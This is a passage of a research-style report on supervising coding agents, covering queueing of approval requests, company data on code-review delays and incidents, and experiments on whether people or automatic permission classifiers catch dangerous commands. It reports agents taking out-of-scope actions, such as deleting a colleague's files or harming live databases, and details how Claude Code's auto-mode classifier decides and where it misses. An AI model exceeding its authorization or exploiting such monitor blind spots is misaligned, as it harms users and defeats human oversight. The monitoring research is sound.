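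These figures can't be used directly as handling times. Parnin and Rugaber couldn't tell why a programmer had stopped, and programmers may have spent some of the longest delays debugging before they could edit anything. Approving a harmless command also takes much less context than continuing a half-written function. Answering a question about the design of the export may be more like continuing the function.

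The number of other tasks a supervisor handles before returning to an agent probably matters too. *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (Shakeri Hossein Abad, Karras and colleagues, 2018) uses a theory of memory in which a person's recall of a suspended task declines with time and with each competing task. In the queueing example with three agents, the supervisor returns to each one after about 38 minutes and two other requests, compared with about an hour and nine other requests when there are ten agents. If the theory applies here, handling time should rise as agents are added, and the table makes large teams look better than they are.

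Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues also studied 4,910 recorded tasks of 17 developers. They found that self-interruptions were more disruptive than external ones, although most of the 132 developers they surveyed believed the opposite. A supervisor who keeps leaving other work to check on the agents may therefore be disrupted more than one who waits for an alert.

Software can shorten the recovery. Parnin and DeLine compared ordinary notes with two kinds of automatic reminder, both based on a record of the programmer's earlier activity. Programmers who had either kind of reminder were twice as likely to complete interrupted tasks as those who had only notes. Pu and colleagues tried to prevent people from losing context by adding a second chat beside the agent's, which listed the agent's decisions and let people develop ideas while they waited. The 16 participants switched away less and felt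 less distracted, but their mental workload rose because they had to interpret the suggestions. A display that keeps a person involved with one agent could leave less attention for the others.

### Batches, priorities and shared supervisors

The model also assumes that the supervisor only serves agents, one request at a time, but many supervisors have work of their own. If getting back into that work takes 15 minutes, a supervisor loses two hours to eight separate questions, but only half an hour if the same questions come in two batches. However, if the supervisor checks for questions once an hour, each one waits 30 minutes on average before the supervisor starts on it. Batching is therefore best for questions that leave the agent free to do something else.

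*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) includes such work in a model of several agents that share one person. An agent can look for the missing information itself, ask the person, or do parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. It can also withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer. The coder could ask about refunds at the start and build the export button in the meantime.

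Wang and colleagues' model gives each task its own cost of delay and counts the interruption separately from the time spent answering. If only the person can answer, every answer takes equally long, and no agent has other work, the person should answer the question with the highest cost of delay first. In the general case, they prove that no ranking that scores each task on its own is always best, because the right choice depends on what else is waiting. They propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The simulations treat each task's urgency and a search's chance of success as known, but a real team would have to estimate them.

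Several supervisors can also share a queue. In the textbook's example, ten repairers look after 60 machines. The factory makes 35.3 parts a day if each repairer has six machines and 39.7 if all ten share all 60, because then no repairer stands idle while a machine waits for somebody else. By the same reasoning, agents would wait 8.5 minutes if two supervisors had six agents each, and 5.9 minutes if the supervisors shared all 12.

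This assumes that either supervisor can answer any agent equally fast, but each would have to keep up with 12 tasks instead of six. If this made each request take one minute longer, the wait would rise to 8.9 minutes, slightly worse than not sharing. Sharing works better for requests that need little background, such as routine permission prompts, than for questions about a particular design.

### What the waiting costs

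A waiting agent generates no text, so it costs the company little, though it does occupy some memory. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, studied agent sessions in commercial use, including 178,799 from a single day. Sessions often sat idle for minutes or hours between steps while the servers kept their data in memory. Moving that data out reduced memory use by a factor of 4.6, so providers can make idle agents even cheaper.

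Giving a waiting agent another task can be worse than leaving it idle. *Switch-SWE (2026)* tested seven coding agents that had to leave a task unfinished, work on other unfinished tasks from the same repository, and then return. Their completion rate on the original tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points lower than when they worked without interruption, and the work cost more. An added module recovered 5.5 to 15.5 points in one coding tool. Without such a module, a team would probably do better to open a separate session for the other task, though this adds another agent to the supervisor's queue.

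A company may reasonably run ten agents even if they work only 49% of the time, because an engineer's hour costs much more than an agent's and spare agents ensure that the engineer always has something to answer. The delay to finished work is a better reason to run fewer. In the example, when the team goes from six agents to ten, it finishes 21% more tickets, but each takes 37% longer. The delay does little harm to a backlog of small clean-ups, but if customers are waiting for the billing export, or five other tickets depend on it, six agents may be the better choice.

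An agent can avoid the delay by guessing the answer and carrying on. If it works through a 25-minute wait and guesses wrong one time in five, it wastes five minutes of work on average instead of sitting idle for 25. As with merging before review, this makes sense only if mistakes are easy to undo, and they may not be once other agents have built on them.

*SARC (2026)*, a framework for governing agents, therefore compares the expected wait with how long someone can still undo an action without growing costs. If the wait is longer, the person responds too late to serve as a safeguard. Suppose the company holds invoices for 15 minutes before sending them. A supervisor with six agents would usually get to a question about them in time, but one with ten usually wouldn't. Referring more cases to people also lengthens the wait for every case, so a team needs to know how many people are available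 to answer before it chooses a referral rule.

A long queue may also make each answer less reliable. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, every minute spent on one check delays all the other tasks. As the queue grows, the most efficient reviewer lets more low- and medium-risk work through unchecked and spends less time on the rest, so more mistakes get through when the agents are producing the most work.

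## What company data show about review delays and finished work

The queueing model predicts that work will wait longer for review when agents produce more of it. Company records can show whether this happens in practice and whether customers get more finished software.

### More code than finished tickets

The broadest evidence comes from customers of Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses Jellyfish's records on about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records include saved changes, pull requests, tickets and calendars, so the researchers could follow work from the first line of code to the closed ticket.

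Because firms started using coding agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted them. If code output rises by 50% at a firm that adopts agents and by 20% at firms that haven't, the estimated effect is the difference, 30 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if the firms would have changed in the same way without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which has little to do with a firm's growth. But if a firm also tightened its review rules when it adopted agents, the estimate would combine both effects.

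After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues, which are tickets in the task tracker Jira whose code has gone into use. The number of resolved issues rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%. This count would miss an improvement if each ticket now contained more work, so they also used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each ticket. The average predicted time didn't change.

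Those results are from the August 2026 version of the paper. A November revision added five months of data and found a larger effect. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes the revision, and Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, gives the review figures from the August version:

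| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the August version's upper limit, so the widely reported finding that agents produce more code but no more software is out of date. Still, code grew about three times as much as finished work. Woodruff suspects firms that pay for engineering analytics are better organized than most, in which case other firms may have gained less.

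*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 500,000 GitHub developers. According to Pipeline Mag, autonomous agents raised commits by 240%, but projects by only 80% and releases by 30%. The paper also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

They explain the shrinking gains by the steps that people still perform, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not very easily. A standard production formula shows what it implies. If A and H are AI and human effort relative to where they started, and both matter equally at first, then

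output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling AI effort while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. This example assumes equal weights, but with any weights, output soon stops growing unless people also do their part of the work faster or software takes over some of it.

### Too few reviewers or poorer drafts

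A pull request can spend a long time in review because nobody has opened it, or because the reviewer and the author keep going back and forth. The November revision separates the two. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer once it had started. (The total rose by slightly less than either part, so the estimates presumably don't cover exactly the same pull requests.)

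The longer wait suggests that there are too few reviewers. Firms did try to provide more, and Woodruff estimates that labor spent on review rose 43.4% while labor spent on coding fell 22.7%. But a firm can't assign just any engineer to a review. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, compared with the 17.2% expected if reviewers had been chosen at random. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior colleague could approve changes on their project, and that this colleague looked at the junior's work about once a week.

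The drafts also seem to have gotten worse. In the August data, reviewers requested changes on about 25% of pull requests after adoption, up from 13%, although pull requests hadn't grown significantly in size. If agents submit code that needs more repair, adding reviewers would shorten the queue but wouldn't fix the cause. In that case, the firm would do better to give its agents clearer tickets, more tests to run before submitting, or a better model.

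The August figures allow a rough comparison of the two causes. If each pull request needs one reading, plus a second when the reviewer requests changes, a firm with 100 pull requests used to need 113 readings. With 123 pull requests and a quarter of them sent back, it now needs about 154. If the drafts had stayed as good as before, it would need 139. So 26 of the 41 extra readings come from the larger number of pull requests and 15 from worse drafts. This probably understates the effect of poor drafts, because a draft with more faults also takes longer to read and may come back more than once.

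Reviewers may also have become stricter. The same junior engineer said that after AI-generated code caused outages, the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve any such code. Requests for changes could then rise even if the drafts were as good as before. Chen and Stratton's data can't separate stricter review from a real decline in quality. The difference matters because a firm might relax an overly strict rule but shouldn't lower its standards to accept bad code.

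Volume alone can lengthen reviews, though. Jellyfish reports that after it turned on an AI reviewer, its own engineering team produced twice as many pull requests and reviewers requested 39% fewer changes, but each pull request took longer from start to finish. The company attributes the delay to competition for reviewers' attention. It sells tools for measuring AI's effects, so it isn't a neutral observer, but poorer drafts probably didn't cause the delay, since reviewers requested fewer changes.

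CircleCI, which sells software that runs tests automatically, reports something similar across its customers. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analyses more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. The shared code broke less often than at the start of the year, and teams repaired it faster. But runs on unmerged work on a typical day had risen by 40% since the first quarter, and most teams weren't delivering any faster. Better code evidently didn't clear the backlog, although it's unclear from these data how much of it was waiting for a person.

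In a simulation that Chen and Stratton added in November, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding. These figures depend on their model of how firms work, and nobody has observed review speeding up that much. Woodruff worries that managers will pursue the larger increase by making review look faster, for example by setting a target for the time to merge. Such a target would reduce the measured delay whether or not anyone still understood the changes.

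### A company that set out to double its pull requests

Company averages can't show what happens to an individual pull request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a target of doubling the number of pull requests engineers merged within a year. The engineers had unlimited use of commercial AI tools, so the results are closer to the best case than to the average.

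The company reached the target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and their median size grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. He et al. compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to the tools. The rest came from something that affected everyone at once, which may or may not have been AI.

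The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mainly with automated review, which rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. It seems that the company's capacity for careful reading was nearly fixed, and that most of the added work got a lighter human review or none.

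He and colleagues also compared pull requests the company had labeled as AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge and drew about 9% more comments, but they went through no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues conclude that a shortage of reviewers caused the delay, rather than faulty drafts.

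But a shortage of reviewers should also delay other pull requests in the same month, so it doesn't easily explain why the AI-written ones were slower. Perhaps reviewers needed longer to understand the code, or gave it lower priority. The measurement also starts only after a reviewer has opened the pull request, so it excludes the initial wait for a reviewer. The company-wide figures are much better evidence of a shortage than this comparison.

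The flat number of revision rounds seems to contradict the near doubling of requested changes that Chen and Stratton found. The results may differ because Chen and Stratton compared whole firms before and after adoption, so their figure includes the effects of stricter rules and any other change in how a firm reviews, while He and colleagues compared pull requests under the same rules. The result from He and colleagues may also reflect how developers use AI, since the labeled pull requests could be safer changes.

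The company's data don't suggest a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code. These measures don't capture slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to change, and He and colleagues had no data on incidents.

### Taking the easy changes out of the queue

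If reviewers are scarce, a team can stop sending them every change. Assembled, which makes customer support software, did this after its engineers said they felt much faster but its delivery records showed only slightly more merges. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that the median wait for a first review had grown from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026. This is a direct measurement of queue time. It excludes any back-and-forth after the first review begins, though back-and-forth on other pull requests can lengthen the wait by keeping reviewers busy. The pull requests had also grown to 2.5 times their earlier size, so each reviewer had more to read.

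The company built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk pull requests and leaves the rest to people. The number of merged pull requests rose to 2.4 times what it was before the company used agents. In the three weeks after the full launch, the reviewer approved 43% of merged pull requests. If both figures apply to the same weeks, people were still approving about 1.4 times as many pull requests as before the company used agents.

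Wang was most surprised that merges of large pull requests, which the software generally didn't approve, rose to 3.5 times their earlier number. He thinks reviewers could concentrate better once small changes stopped interrupting them. That is plausible, but the baseline predates agents, which write larger pull requests, so the number of large ones would have risen anyway. The 90th-percentile wait for large pull requests held steady. This fits the queueing model, in which automating the short requests left people about as slow to answer the longer ones as before.

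Weekly bug reports fell by 27%, and the share of changes that engineers later undid stayed at 0.8%. Wang cautions that three weeks is too short to be sure, since customers often report bugs later. The company also saw much more refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does. Engineers had often felt that a small clean-up wasn't worth a colleague's time, but now they could get an answer in about eight minutes. Some of the increase is therefore work that nobody would have attempted before, and it may be worth less to customers than the features that had been waiting in the queue.

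Wang expects the delay to move next to specification, testing or deciding what to build. Anthropic reports that daily merges in its source control (the system that stores code and combines changes) grew from about 2,500 in May 2026 to over 30,000 in September, and that the delay moved to another part of the system. A company that speeds up review may need to expand the supporting systems before it benefits. Anthropic's figure, like OpenAI's for Symphony, is a count of merged changes and doesn't measure how much useful work was done.

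### How long agents' pull requests wait

Waits vary widely between projects. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 merged pull requests by six agents in public repositories, from May and June 2026. The median time to merge ranged from 11 minutes for OpenAI Codex to 4.3 hours for Cursor. People reviewed 87.5% of Cursor's pull requests and 38.7% of Codex's, which may account for much of the difference. However, GitHub Copilot's pull requests had a median time to merge of 43 minutes, even though people reviewed 78.3% of them.

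These times probably understate how long agents' pull requests take overall, because the sample includes only merged ones and would omit a change still waiting after three months. Of the pull requests in the sample, 44.3% had no human reviewer, so their times measure how quickly projects merge without human review, not how quickly people work.

Comparisons between agents are also misleading if the agents do different work. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), Claude Code's pull requests waited longer for a first review than those of other agents, but its median pull request was about eight times as large. Reviewers may put off a large change until they have time to read it. The researchers also compared pull requests of similar size, but they had no data on the tasks each agent received, so they couldn't rule out that Claude Code got the harder ones.

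Even a clear change over time may have nothing to do with agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same trend appeared among 228 developers in repositories without agents. Company data such as Assembled's have no such comparison group, so some of the change there could have happened without agents. Reviews also got faster in these open-source repositories but slower at Jellyfish's customers. Open-source maintainers have no duty to review a change at all, which might be part of the reason.

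LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. In the same survey, 38% said reviews had slowed since AI tools arrived, and 25% said they had sped up.

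The survey is reasonable evidence that many teams feel review delays, but weak evidence about what would remove them. CodeRabbit, which sponsored it, sells AI review software and benefits if companies believe that review is their main problem. The answers are also opinions about cause. An engineer who waits two days for approval may not know whether the reviewer was overloaded, on holiday or repairing someone else's bad draft. Few respondents could have checked their answers against good records, since 24% said their organizations track no review metrics and only 22% said they track defects that reach users.

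### Incidents at Honeycomb

Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, reports in its unusually detailed *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 per day in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Merges more than doubled while the company had no software approving changes in place of people.

Honeycomb had about 18.5 incidents per quarter in 2024 and 32 in the first quarter of 2026, 1.7 times as many. Pull requests had risen to about 2.5 times their earlier level, so incidents per pull request had fallen by about a third. The company appeared able to ship much more without a matching rise in failures.

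The next quarter had 53 incidents, 2.9 times the baseline, though pull request volume stayed roughly flat. Over both quarters, incidents were 2.3 times the baseline. If pull request volume was 2.5 times the baseline, there were about 8% fewer incidents per pull request. If it only doubled, as Honeycomb also reports for its overall merges, there were about 15% more. Honeycomb now says incidents grew roughly in proportion to changes.

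Quarterly counts this small also vary by chance. If incidents happen independently and 46 are expected in a quarter, the count typically varies by about seven in either direction. The 53 incidents in the second quarter are within that range, so they don't show that quality suddenly fell. The 32 in the first quarter are further from 46, but one unusually good quarter is little evidence of a lasting improvement.

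Honeycomb reports no spectacular failure caused by AI, such as a deleted database, and credits limits it had already built into its systems. These limits keep a fault in one component from spreading and let engineers turn off a new feature quickly. Still, 53 incidents take nearly three times as much work as 18.5 if each needs the same amount, and Honeycomb acknowledges strain on the teams that handle them. A count of merged pull requests doesn't include the time spent on incidents.

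The record can't show how much of this was due to agents, because Honeycomb also hired engineers, invested in its internal tools and moved people to new projects over the same period. Some AI-written changes also replaced ones that people would otherwise have written. Honeycomb calls itself an outlier and cites a study of roughly 400 companies by the analytics firm DX, in which AI use rose by 65% but pull requests rose by only about 8% on average.

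## Whether people catch errors when asked to approve

Merge times and incident counts show how fast a company approves changes and how often something breaks, but not whether the approvers looked at the work. To learn that, researchers have to plant a known fault and record who stops it, as Anthropic did with permission prompts.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not which behavior the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers with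 auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which software approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked only six that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
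|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the person and the software, 943 dangerous commands would have been blocked. Adding a person to the software raises detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and a person spends five seconds on each prompt, catching one more dangerous command would take about 240 hours.

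The testers were less likely to block the commands that auto mode missed. They blocked six of those 116, but would have blocked about 16 if they had been as likely to notice them as any others. Perhaps the commands that the software classified as harmless also looked harmless to people.

If a person had the final say on every command the software blocked, and approved commands as readily as the testers did, only the 137 commands (13.0%) that both the software and the testers rejected would be stopped. People might read more carefully when software has already blocked a command, but the experiment didn't test this.

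The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a comparison between different people. Attention probably fades, but testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may include more careless people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show each tester the dangerous command.

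### How the automatic check decides

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order in which auto mode handles a proposed action. The first step that applies settles the matter:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it, or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule so broad that it would let the agent run whatever code it liked.
2. Claude Code approves most actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder. Some protected files, such as Git's own records, are exceptions.
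3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that either allows the action or blocks it.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a notice and looks for another way to do the task.

On the billing ticket, the coder could edit the export function without a check, but a command to delete invoices from the database would go to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second, which reasons about them before deciding.

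The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could bias its decision, or the results of commands, which might contain misleading text from outside. It therefore sometimes lacks a fact it needs. For example, if the agent looks up a list of jobs and then cancels number 4127, the classifier can't tell whose job that was.

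The user must have authorized an action, even if it would be useful for the task. For instance, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them from the shared repository. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. But the two stages together missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified something the user said as consent.

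After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Once the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can also approve a blocked action by hand, or write a rule that certain commands always need a person's approval. If an agent is running where nobody can answer, it skips the action and continues.

A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier then blocks deployments until the user lifts the limit. But the limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must stay in force.

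Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode.

### Commands that are wrong only in context

The experiment's commands were clearly dangerous and had replaced whatever the agent proposed, so they probably had little to do with the tester's task. Software that compares each action with the user's request should therefore catch them fairly easily. An ordinary command that breaks a rule nobody mentioned would be harder to catch.

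Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such commands independently in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks from a benchmark whose requests are deliberately vague. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say that it may delete only the user's own. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the automatic check approves. Claude Code's check approved 13 of its agent's 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80%).

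Most of these errors came from missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and had the checks judge the same actions again:

| Check | Out-of-scope actions approved: before, after | Permitted actions blocked: before, after |
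|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

Claude Code's "before" figure differs from the original 54% because the check didn't always give the same answer. On the same 24 actions, it made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes in three rounds.

Using a stronger model was no substitute for the added sentence. Codex and Qwen Code approved at least as many out-of-scope actions with a stronger model. Claude Code approved fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage. Refusals count as blocks, so Claude Code also blocked many more permitted actions.

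When the agents repeated the full tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. A clear limit can evidently prevent a bad action before any check is needed. But the added sentences were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will leave things out.

Codex's check did not always block out-of-scope actions, even when the rule was clear. In one round, it rated 76 of the 84 such actions as poorly authorized but approved 16 of those 76, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

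Yang and colleagues didn't test people on these commands. The user in the example may well know whose files they are, so a person could supply information the software lacks. That is the best case for a human check, but the check works only if the person reads the prompt.

The text of a command may also contain too little information to judge whether it is safe. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) pairs dangerous commands with harmless twins that have the same request and command but run a safe program. Automatic approvers that read only the text blocked both kinds alike. A system that first ran each command in a copy of the workspace and observed the effects did less harm and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. The experiment tested software, but people face the same problem when a prompt shows only a command. They could judge "This will delete 4,200 invoices" more easily than the name of a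 script.

### A study in which people caught more

People did much better in an independent experiment by Ting Yan (not the Yan who wrote Cognition's essays), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, and still allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

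The study's conditions were much easier than a developer's. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. There were only 18 prompts, more than a third of them for unrequested actions, and supervising was the participants' only task. A developer answers far more prompts, nearly all for harmless actions, while doing other work.

Participants blocked 79% of unrequested attempts to post publicly that the user was traveling, but only 12% of unrequested calls to the airport to confirm a flight. Participants who approved an extra action may therefore have noticed it and been happy with it, which is unlikely for the commands in Anthropic's experiment.

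Reducing the number of prompts didn't make people stricter. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of the unrequested ones. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among participants who were asked about every action. Ting Yan recruited some of the third group separately, so the groups may have differed from the start. A larger cut, say from 200 prompts to ten, might have more effect.

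### Serious harm in real sessions

The experiments used planted commands and simulated actions. Anthropic also looked for actual harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data, and had a model grade each one on two scales from 0 to 10. The first scale measured the severity of the harm, from 0 for overwriting a scratch file to 10 for irreversible harm to the whole company. Deleting rows from a live database was a 7. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

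Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as the experiment's result, but it doesn't show that auto mode made sessions safer overall, because Anthropic reports no rate for all sessions. Auto mode could still have had more harmful sessions if more of its sessions were flagged. For example, if there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode, the percentages would correspond to 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode.

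The users were also not randomly assigned to a mode. Some may have kept manual approval for work on live systems, where mistakes are more serious. If the model that graded the sessions misjudges consent in the same way as the classifier, it will miss some of the harm the classifier let through.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures while announcing the new default, so independent evidence is especially valuable. In a blog post with the same title as the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. The newsletter Resilient Cyber likewise recommends combining automatic checks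 with fixed limits on what an agent can reach.

Anthropic calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Approval fatigue and complacency

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts carefully after approving many of them. Anthropic reports it, as do Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. They work at Cursor, which sells a similar automatic check.

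People gradually respond less to a repeated signal, which psychologists call habituation. Automation complacency is a related problem, in which people check a system too little because it usually works. If only one prompt in 100 is harmful, someone who approves them all without reading is right 99 times and gets little warning before the harmful one. When one of six agents needs approval, its supervisor is nearly always busy with another. Research reviewed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people also monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks.

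People who know about the automatic check might rely on it and read prompts even less carefully. A person would then add less than the 0.6 percentage points calculated from Anthropic's experiment, where the testers had no reason to think that software would catch what they missed.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, not significantly lower than the 67% among the others. Developers who review code carefully may therefore still approve a harmful command, such as one that deletes data without leaving any trace in the code.

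Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, but these are associations in self-reported data, so they can't show that inspecting the code made people more careful.

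Fatigue also affects the rules people set for future approvals. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Without an automatic check, many users would therefore have no check at all. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference, so software shouldn't treat them as permission for the future. They also recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the agent's whole approach. Otherwise, a user who stops one deletion may soon face another command with the same purpose.

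### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The higher rate suggests that many users consider plans rather than approve them automatically. This is understandable, because a plan usually describes the work in words and raises choices the user may have an opinion about.

But a rejection rate isn't a detection rate. Let b be the share of proposals that are bad, d the share of bad proposals that people reject, and f the share of good ones they reject. The overall rejection rate is then

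b × d + (1 − b) × f.

A rejection rate alone doesn't show how well people catch errors. A reviewer who rejects 3% of prompts could be perfect, if 3% are bad. But if a fifth are bad, a reviewer with the same rejection rate who never rejects a good prompt misses 85% of the bad ones. If half of all plans are bad, users who reject 39% of plans might be catching 78% of the bad ones and rejecting no good ones. Or they might be rejecting 39% of the good plans and 39% of the bad ones, which is no better than chance.

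Users may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or want to add something. The 39% is therefore good evidence that people take part in planning, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch. To find that out, researchers would have to plant faults in plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

### From approving actions to interrupting them

With experience, many users stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), a study published in February, analyzed how people use Claude Code. As The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, new users let Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with roughly 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from about 5% of turns to around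 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work the agent does before it stops.)

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, more automatic approval isn't simply a sign of complacency. Anthropic therefore argues against requiring a person to approve every action, which it says would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

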